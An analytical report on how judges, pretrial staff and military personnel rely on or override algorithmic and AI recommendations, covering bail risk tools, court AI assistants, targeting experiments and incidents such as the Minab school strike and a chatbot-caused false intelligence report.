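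Judges were more likely to be lenient to White defendants than to Black defendants with the same high score, and youth does not explain this difference. Statewide, the tool had no detectable effect on racial disparities, perhaps because judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly. But the racial gap grew in the courts that responded most to the tool. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this partly to Black defendants' higher scores and partly to judges treating Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. They also found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, the opposite of what one would expect if judges gradually stopped thinking for themselves.

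A recommendation can also change a decision by protecting the judge from blame. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. If a judge releases someone with a low score who then reoffends, the judge can cite the score. This could explain why sentences fell on average after Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders, even though the state designed it only to permit longer sentences for people with high scores.

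Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found similar behaviour among Kentucky bail judges, who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright thinks the recommendation made leniency less risky for the judge. If so, a judge can follow a recommendation without believing it is more accurate than their own view. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* describes the opposite danger, in which a high-risk rating becomes a default that a judge is reluctant to overrule.

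### Staff who change the score first

Other people sometimes override a risk tool before a judge does. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in or around the US pretrial system and visited eight local agencies or courts. Most of the interviews were in Virginia, where pretrial officers question defendants in jail, fill in the risk form and send the judge a report.

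The form leaves plenty of room for judgement. One officer counted a defendant as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, including informal jobs, while a colleague in the same office required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Officers also disagreed about what counted as a history of drug abuse. One described changing the answers on employment and drugs when a defendant's score was close to a cutoff: "I will go back and play with it". The officer sometimes kept the new answers if they changed the recommendation.

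Virginia's officers can also recommend something different from the tool if they give written reasons. State guidelines limit this to 15 per cent of cases, but an officer can get round the limit by describing the defendant's circumstances in the report without recording an override. Some officers overrode recommendations to release people who used heroin because they feared those people would die, a risk the score does not measure. Others overrode the tool to protect themselves. One said he opposed bond for anyone accused of rape, and preferred to "let the judge override me" so that nobody could blame his agency. Another agency put a disclaimer on every report saying that the recommendation did not reflect its staff's opinions.

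Sometimes there is no score. Officers suspected jail guards of falsely reporting that defendants had declined an interview, to save themselves from arranging it. A public defender told Riley that courts held the missing interview against the client.

These interviews don't show how common this behaviour is, but they reveal a problem with override rates. If an officer changes an answer and the judge follows the new score, the records show agreement with the tool even though the officer overruled it. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers openly recommended overrides in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly all of them for detention. A judge who followed such a recommendation was deferring to a colleague rather than judging the tool independently.

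Central control reduces some of this variation. Kentucky calculates PSA scores in state-run call centres, without an interview. But its pretrial officers still write reports about defendants' finances, conduct and drug use, and can use these reports to steer a judge away from the recommendation.

### Modest effects and unmeasured bias

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their 2026 review that risk tools have had "at most, very modest" effects on courts, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They point to frequent overrides, the null result in Dane County and the declining influence of Virginia's tool. They also cite a 2019 review of 22 studies by Viljoen and colleagues, which found 37 per cent lower odds of incarceration where courts used risk tools. That effect would be more than modest, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

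The conclusion about over-reliance is persuasive about average accuracy. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have forecast more accurately had they followed the tool more closely, which fits algorithm aversion better than automation bias. But a small average effect can hide a large effect on borderline cases, as in Kentucky. Even the mid-Atlantic judges, who rejected more than half of the detention recommendations, were 14 percentage points less likely to release someone when the recommendation switched from release to detention.

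These studies barely measure whether judges inherit a tool's bias against a group. The Dane County trial could compare errors by race with and without the recommendation, but it was too small to detect a modest effect. In the mid-Atlantic city, every judge saw the score, so Angelova and colleagues could compare the judges only with the tool, not with judges who hadn't seen the score. They found that about a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap than the tool did among people who posed the same risk.

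The Virginia study compares sentences with and without the tool, but not errors. The wider racial gap in the most responsive courts would be consistent with inherited bias if the scores exaggerated Black defendants' risk, but the study does not establish that they did. The lack of a statewide change is also inconclusive, because the data could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. The review's conclusion therefore covers how much judges follow risk tools on average, and provides little evidence about whether the tools' errors against particular groups affect the final decision.

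### Judges who use language models

Judges have begun to use AI tools that are very different from risk scores. More than 60 per cent of US federal judges have used an AI tool at least once in their work, and 22.4 per cent do so weekly or daily, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). They use these tools most often for legal research. A language model can supply an argument or a draft as well as a recommendation, so a judge may find it harder to separate the software's contribution from their own.

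In the largest experiment, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received the assistant but only a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course. Courts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases, an estimated 6.3 per cent more at the typical level of exposure. Appeals fell slightly, and the researchers found little sign of new gender or religious bias in the language of the judges' opinions.

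Those results are encouraging, but they are weak tests of whether judges corrected the assistant. An appeal requires a losing party who spots a mistake and can afford to contest it, and an unfair ruling can use neutral language. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that about a fifth of the judges' prompts delegated a substantial part of the job to the assistant, for example by asking for the best decision. Training reduced the share of inappropriate requests.

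Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, measured accuracy directly. In a debt case, a court can rule for the lender by default if the borrower never responds, but it must first check that the paperwork meets several legal requirements. The researchers gave 66 law students real case files from Los Angeles. Half the reviews came with recommendations from a language model, which quoted the passages it relied on. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the seven requirements:

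| Requirement | Students alone | Students with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Amount of the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Borrower's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

Students who used the AI were also about 26 per cent faster. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes. They did slightly better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, although the difference could be due to chance.

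This is a better result than most bail judges achieved with a risk score, and the task probably explains much of the difference. The correct answer was in the case file and the AI showed the students where to look, whereas a bail judge has to predict what a defendant will do. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, while court staff in Los Angeles average four. When the researchers changed the borrowers' names to suggest a different race or gender, the AI's accuracy hardly changed, but they did not test whether the names affected how students treated its advice.

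Other experiments put the model in the judge's place. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had earlier decided. A sympathetic portrait of the defendant swayed the judges but not the model or a group of law students. An irrelevant cue may have distracted the judges, or they may have been showing mercy, though the law did not allow for it here. But *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes a different case in which sympathy swayed neither judges nor GPT.

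A model that ignores sympathy could still have political leanings. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) doubt that a supervising judge can do enough to stop ideological bias, so they test whether making a model reason through established legal doctrine restrains it. Their subjects are models, however. None of these experiments gave judges a draft with a known bias and then measured their rulings, as the emergency-call experiment did with clinicians.

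## What experiments show about soldiers and AI target recommendations

Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study would have forecast better if they had followed the tool more closely. Researchers disagree about whether soldiers will also rely on AI too little or will rely on it too much. Soldiers might rely on it too much because an officer in a fast-moving fight has little time to check a recommendation, and accepting it is easier. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe another motive, called moral buffering, where someone who acts on a machine's advice feels less to blame if the result is a disaster. Soldiers might instead rely on AI too little. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, points to research suggesting that people are often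 reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high, as they are in an air strike.

Decisions about targets are often urgent and grave, so an officer could feel pressure from both the lack of time and the high stakes. Four studies have tested parts of this, mostly with military participants, but none varied time and stakes separately, so they cannot show which pressure is stronger.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

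Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. Participants practised on five pictures with feedback, then judged ten more under a time limit. After most answers, a human analyst or an AI algorithm offered an identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described this "team member" as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time.

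Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The last five rounds were harder because participants had seven seconds to answer instead of ten and a key feature of the aircraft was hidden. Participants switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in those rounds. That fits the prediction about time pressure, but the hidden feature may also explain the increase, as may tiredness, since the hard rounds always came last. Someone who cannot see an aircraft's tail has a good reason to listen to an adviser who claims to recognise the aircraft.

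Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. They combined each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the highest. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. Their explanation is that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are aware of its limits.

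The right-hand side of that curve is based on few people. The fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. A switching rate also cannot show whether the trust was warranted, so the 16 per cent could reflect good judgement or too much suspicion.

Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly during practice. When those with little AI background switched answers after AI advice, only about half of the switches replaced a wrong answer with a right one, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most AI background. Switching improves accuracy only when that share is above half, and the same is true of overrides.

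When the adviser was described as well tested, participants switched their answers most often for a human analyst, but when it was described as still in testing, they switched more often for the AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect a half-trained human to make more mistakes than a half-trained algorithm.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains many of the US Army's future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent.

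The same paper also gives rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, from a regression that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Most of the difference comes from the denominators:

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which the person followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
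| Share of wrong-advice rounds, if these were half of the total | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Regression estimate, from wrong-advice rounds only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The higher pair of figures is the better guide to how often a mistaken recommendation misleads someone, because the lower pair also includes rounds in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow.

Even the higher pair of figures understates how often wrong advice changed a right answer, because it includes rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong. In those rounds the participant already agreed with the wrong advice, so it could not mislead them. Civilians probably had more of these rounds than cadets, since they got only 52 per cent of the practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, while cadets got 77 per cent. The true gap between the groups may therefore be wider than in the table.

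Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias and that military training did not reduce it. But they seem to have counted anyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice. If the advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, the 229 "rejections" make up 89 per cent of the 258 rounds with correct advice. Cadets who were right in most practice rounds can hardly have needed correcting that often, so they had probably already given the right answer in many of these rounds. The figures therefore do not measure how often either group rejected helpful advice.

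Calling this aversion is also a problem, because a cadet who could identify 77 per cent of aircraft unaided would have done worse by always following an adviser that was right half the time. The participants could not have known this, since the instructions described some of the advisers as extensively tested.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. For civilians the description made almost no difference. Cadets were also more sceptical of AI in general. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas more civilians agreed.

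West Point's training may have produced these differences, but the study cannot establish that, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. People were not randomly assigned to become cadets. The cadet group was 72 per cent men and the civilian group 43 per cent, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part. The civilians also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a wing shape does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but willingness to trust an AI adviser might depend on such knowledge.

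The knowledge curve does not explain the cadets' results well either. Their average AI background score was 0.41, on a slightly revised version of the scale. That is near the earlier curve's peak, so they should have been among the people most likely to defer.

### A copy of a real targeting system

The experiments in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) most closely resemble the work of a targeting cell. According to the abstract, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Schneier quotes the abstract in full in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

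Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. Shereshevsky reports that the gap was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and that it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. He does not give the size of the gap and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

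The result is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust a machine more than a person. It is weaker evidence that they trust the machine the right amount, because the comparison is only between two sources and participants could have relied too heavily on both. For example, an officer who approves 95 per cent of strikes proposed by colleagues and 90 per cent of those proposed by software would look averse to algorithms in this design, but may not be scrutinising either set of proposals.

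The larger gap in high-harm cases also has two possible explanations. Participants may have trusted the software less when more civilians were at risk, or they may always have trusted it slightly less, but this affected their decisions only when they needed to be more certain. For example, an officer might think a target is 85 per cent likely to be lawful when a colleague proposes it and 80 per cent likely when the software does. If a wrongful strike is as bad as a missed target, the officer needs a probability above 50 per cent and approves both. If a wrongful strike is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 83 per cent and the officer approves only the colleague's target, even though their trust in the software hasn't changed.

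Nor does closing the gap necessarily mean that judgement has improved. In this invented example, software proposes 100 targets, 80 of them lawful, and officers approve 75 of every 100 targets that human analysts propose:

| Approvals of the software's targets | Lawful | Not lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With little information | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| With more information, and better judgement | 73 | 2 | 75 |
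| With more information, but only more approvals | 60 | 15 | 75 |

The gap between human and software sources closes completely in both of the last two rows, but officers avoid ten wrongful strikes they would otherwise have approved in one row and approve three more wrongful strikes in the other. The abstract says that explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", which suggests the better outcome, but someone can think carefully about a misleading explanation. If the software picks out the facts that led to its rating, an officer may see three good reasons to strike and none of the reasons against. Researchers could find out which outcome occurs by planting wrong recommendations and checking whether the extra detail makes officers approve fewer of them.

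Approval also depended on factors unrelated to the source of the recommendation. A reader who commented on Schneier's post noted that, in the paper's results, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, so a reviewer who is wary of software can still be too ready to attack.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

Dobos and colleagues tested whether AI labels change a decision to shoot. In 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner operating a remote weapon to protect a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or walked past a friendly soldier. They could shoot by clicking the mouse, but their orders required them to identify hostile intent first. Some strangers had a rifle or another gun, while others had a camera or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels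 like those of an image-recognition system, and others had none. The labels could be right or wrong.

The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether participants decided correctly. The researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong, and suggest that some may have ignored the labels for that reason. People may also prefer what they can see for themselves. Volunteers in the tissue experiments copied wrong labels even though the answer was visible, but the labels in those experiments were right at first, whereas half the labels in the Australian experiment were wrong.

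The trainees could not reliably tell a rifle from a camera by eye. If the published estimates for one set of clips come from an ordinary logistic regression, they imply that participants viewing the sharper footage decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when the stranger had a camera. So they would have shot most of the people holding cameras. These figures are hard to reconcile with Dobos and colleagues' description of the right decision in their scenarios as fairly obvious. A correct label could have prevented such false positives, but participants seem to have made little use of it.

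The study was small, so it does not rule out a moderate effect. For the same footage, the data are compatible with correct labels lowering the odds of a right decision by about a third or raising them by about half, relative to the average clip. If people would otherwise be right half the time, they could be right anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent of the time with correct labels.

### Bias against a group, and the thousandth target

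None of these studies appears to have given participants a system that made more mistakes about one group than another, so they test whether people defer to a recommendation but not whether they inherit its bias. One set of the Australian clips varied the stranger's sex, and participants decided correctly more often when the stranger was a man. But the wrong labels were not aimed at either sex, so this difference did not come from a biased system. To test for inherited bias, an experiment would need something like the emergency-call study, with software that wrongly flagged, for example, people in one style of dress more often than others, and a comparison group that judged the same people without the software.

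Low deference would limit inherited bias but not remove it. Suppose officers have no bias of their own and switch to the system's answer in only 10 per cent of disagreements. If the system wrongly flags harmless men from one district 40 percentage points more often than those from another, the officers' decisions would still have a gap of 4 percentage points, or 40 extra men in every thousand. The gap would be wider if officers who felt hostile towards people from that district more readily accepted flags against them. The link between vengefulness and approvals makes this worth testing.

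The experiments were also short. The cadets typically finished the whole survey in 12 minutes, and the Australians watched about four minutes of video. A targeting analyst may review recommendations for weeks, and press reports describe approvals in that sort of work taking about 20 seconds. Trust can grow over time if the system keeps being right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. People have little reason to stop checking an adviser that is wrong half the time, as in the aircraft task. They may stop checking a system that has been right 200 times in a row, which could make its next error more dangerous.

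The aircraft task also did not test for errors of omission, in which people miss a threat when the software fails to flag it. Participants either received a recommendation or had no chance to revise their answer. They worked alone, without a commander pressing for more targets or a procedure that required them to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues note that such a procedure could cause errors even if no individual operator had automation bias, and they propose experiments with teams.

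Even reluctant reviewers can approve many strikes if the software proposes enough targets. Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale by comparing a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. Officers who refused nine in ten of the system's targets would still approve about 1,800 a year.

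## Human review in recent wars and earlier military accidents

Researchers can plant a wrong recommendation in an experiment and observe how people respond, but investigators of a real accident have to work backwards from the result. A wrongful attack can have four different causes. The data may be false or out of date. The software may misread good data. A person may accept a wrong output despite having the means to reject it. Or commanders may have chosen a speed, or a level of confidence, at which some wrongful attacks were bound to happen. These causes need different remedies, since better training for reviewers would not correct an outdated database.

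### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that use radar to track aircraft and missiles and guide missiles to shoot them down. Both have modes ranging from manual identification to firing automatically unless a person intervenes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two because they work in much the same way, but the Army and the Navy taught people to use them very differently.

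During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft that the system had wrongly classified as threats, killing three people. In some of that year's Patriot incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, where it picks out threats but a person has to order the shot. In those cases, an operator deferred to the system's wrong identification of a track and approved firing at it.

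The operators had learned that deference from the Army. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, its training relied on rote drills, and Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the incidents in 2005 and blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including displays, software and procedures that did not suit the mission. The Army favoured speed because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide and missing one can kill many people. But a rule that makes sense against a missile attack produces many more false positives when almost every aircraft overhead is friendly.

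The Navy taught its Aegis crews to rely on their own judgement and warned them that the equipment could fail. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had reported a descending military aircraft, although Aegis had correctly tracked a climbing civilian one.

The crew did not seem to take in what the system showed, according to Kahn and colleagues. The evidence supports this weaker claim rather than the common description of a crew rejecting a correct machine. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. On this account, neither the data nor the software was at fault, and nobody deferred to the system. The case is also a poor example of algorithm aversion, because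 the crew did not knowingly reject the system's answer.

According to a 1991 Navy training manual, if an aircraft has not answered an electronic identification request and time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The manual came out after the Vincennes incident, so it cannot have caused it. But a rule to treat silence as hostile will lead to attacks on harmless aircraft, whether a person or a machine applies it.

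A later Aegis accident involved the same kind of silence. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets in the Red Sea and shot one down. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a network for sharing aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening, and that the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". The tag was accurate, since the system did not know what the jets were. But investigators found that people on the ship wrongly believed their identification systems were working, in which case a missing "friendly" tag would have been some evidence of an enemy. The investigators still held the captain responsible and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to The Washington Times (2025).

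People have also caught serious machine errors. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not pass it on to his superiors. But these famous cases are a poor guide to how often reviewers succeed, because an operator who correctly trusts Patriot's warning about a real missile attracts no attention.

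### Lavender and the error rate commanders accepted

In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli outlet, published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a database that scores people in Gaza for possible attack. The officers said that early in the war staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices, although it was wrong about up to 10 per cent of the people it marked. They said the checks took about 20 seconds and often confirmed little more than that the target was a man.

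The Israeli military disputes this. It denies using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and describes the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It says its analysts must examine each target independently and only a commander can order an attack. Some of this is compatible with the officers' accounts of what they saw people do, because the military was describing its rules. Outsiders do not have the approval records that could settle the matter, so the reported error rate and 20-second review time remain unconfirmed.

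If the reports are right, hurried analysts explain only a small part of the mistakes. The 10 per cent figure reportedly came from a sample that the military checked before it authorised wide use of the list, so senior officers would have known that about 100 of every 1,000 people on it were not militants. A check of the target's sex could remove the women among those 100 but none of the men, however long an analyst spent on it. Requiring the list to be 95 per cent accurate would have halved the mistakes, even if analysts had checked no more carefully.

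The accepted error rate also implies a judgement about how bad a wrongful attack is. By the rule used earlier for bail, someone who is 90 per cent likely to be a lawful target is worth attacking only if killing a civilian by mistake is less than nine times as bad as letting a fighter go. This calculation leaves out relatives and neighbours who may die in the same strike. It also uses the average probability for the whole list, although people near the cut-off would be less likely to be fighters.

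### A thousand targets in one day

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the software suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, but does not give this as the number struck.

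Those claims differ, and the records needed to reconcile them are not public. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reported that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. But it also reported that many locations came from Israeli intelligence, and that the United States had for decades been building target lists for a war with Iran. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Supporting a strike could mean finding the target, or only matching a weapon to a target that an analyst picked ten years earlier.

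The US military has not said how many people checked the first day's targets. Suppose there were 20 reviewers, each working one 12-hour shift:

Minutes per target = 20 × 12 × 60 / 1,000 = 14.4

The time changes a great deal with the workload:

| Work for the same 20 people | Minutes for each check |
|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in a day, one reviewer per target | 14.4 |
| 1,000 targets in a day, two separate checks of each | 7.2 |
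| 13,000 targets spread evenly over 30 days, one reviewer per target | 33 |

Fourteen minutes is plenty for checking a runway full of fighter jets, but it may not be enough for a building that has changed hands, where the reviewer has to find a recent picture, compare it with an old one and look up who uses the address. If 800 of the targets take 5 minutes each and the other 200 take an hour, the work takes 16,000 minutes. The team has only 14,400, so about 27 of the difficult targets would get no proper check. This estimate assumes that reviewers know from the start which 200 are difficult, but a target whose database entry is wrong but stated with confidence will look easy.

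A review can be nominal because the reviewer lacks time, information or authority. A reviewer with an hour but only a seven-year-old photograph doesn't have enough information to reject a target, and one who recognises a school on the target list may have no authority to remove it. A quick approval isn't necessarily nominal, since 20 seconds may be enough to recognise a tank in open desert. A review is more than nominal if the reviewer could have recognised a wrong target and stopped the attack.

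Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review intelligence, but gave no figure. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The opening day may not be the best example of too little time for review, however. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war. Even 3,000 hours would allow three hours for each of 1,000 targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers would normally have looked at fixed targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. A lack of time more naturally explains mistakes later in the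 war, when commanders needed new targets quickly.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was among the buildings hit on the first day. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to The New York Times (2026), satellite images show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016 and that it later had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. A verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. The US military has not officially accepted responsibility, but American officials told reporters that a preliminary inquiry had found the United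 States at fault, so there is little doubt about who fired.

According to the inquiry's early findings, officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, set the coordinates using Defense Intelligence Agency data that still listed the school as a military building. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that an analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.

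In July 2026 CNN reported that senior officers had received warnings that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as Common Dreams relates. Without such warnings, the final reviewers would have had little chance of catching the error, because the fact they needed was in a system they weren't using. The alerts were built into the platform the military uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's sources said that commanders went ahead for the sake of "expediency", because they did not want to hold up the target lists.

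On that account, the software correctly indicated that its data was weak, and people disregarded the warning. That is closer to the Vincennes case than to the Patriot case, and it is the opposite of automation bias. Disregarding the warning is also a decision to accept errors, even if nobody estimated how many. Suppose that 300 targets on a list had gone unchecked for years and that 1 per cent of them had since become civilian sites. A commander who approved all 300 without checking them again should expect to hit three civilian sites.

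AI's role is still disputed. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented it, since a simple search could find the school in Iranian business listings. Reviewers could also have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Other outlets, citing American officials, list over-reliance on AI as a cause, along with the old intelligence and the ignored warnings. The Washington Post could not establish whether Maven had any role in selecting the school. Maven might have passed on the database's false label with a rank and exact coordinates, making it look more current than it was, but nobody has shown that this happened.

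In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident. This is consistent with the old-data account, in which the missile hit the building it was aimed at but the building had been misidentified. The mission's finding does not settle whether anyone who approved the strike knew that children were inside.

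Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous sources, because the Pentagon has not released its findings. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not published them by 26 November.

The same kind of mistake happened in 1999, long before Maven, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

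Since Minab, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Keating reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, has changed the software to re-examine the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. This could catch an old database entry if Maven also checks outside sources such as public maps, as some targeting experts have proposed. It would not help much if commanders were as willing to ignore the new warnings as they reportedly were to ignore the old ones.

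### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed that the report was false in their CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The military sent up aircraft, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship. Before they did, officials looked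 more closely at the underlying intelligence, found that the claim came from the chatbot, and stopped the operation.

Here the model error is fairly clear, and so is the analyst's deference. But the officers who received the report may not have known they were relying on AI, because it was formatted like any other intelligence report. Even someone who distrusts chatbots, as many of the West Point cadets distrusted AI advisers, cannot apply that distrust to a report that looks like a colleague's work. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where a claim came from.

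Human review eventually caught the error because someone went back to the evidence instead of rereading the conclusion. It is not clear what prompted them. Boarding a Chinese ship was an unusual and dangerous step, which may have led officials to take a second look that one building among a thousand would not get. They also had some time while the forces got ready. None of this is a reliable safeguard. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common standard for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The account rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

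### Inherited error and inherited bias

Most of these incidents involve an inherited error, but inherited bias also requires the recommendation to be systematically wrong:

| Case | Did the person inherit the error? | Was it a systematic error in a recommendation? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Yes, where an operator approved the shot | Possibly, since both aircraft it misclassified were allied |
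| USS Vincennes, 1988 | No, the system was right | No |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Partly, from missing identifications | Not shown |
| Lavender | Yes, if the reports are right | Probably, if the reports are right |
| School in Minab | Yes, from a database | Possibly, but Maven's part is unknown |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Yes, until officials checked | Not shown, as it was one wrong answer |

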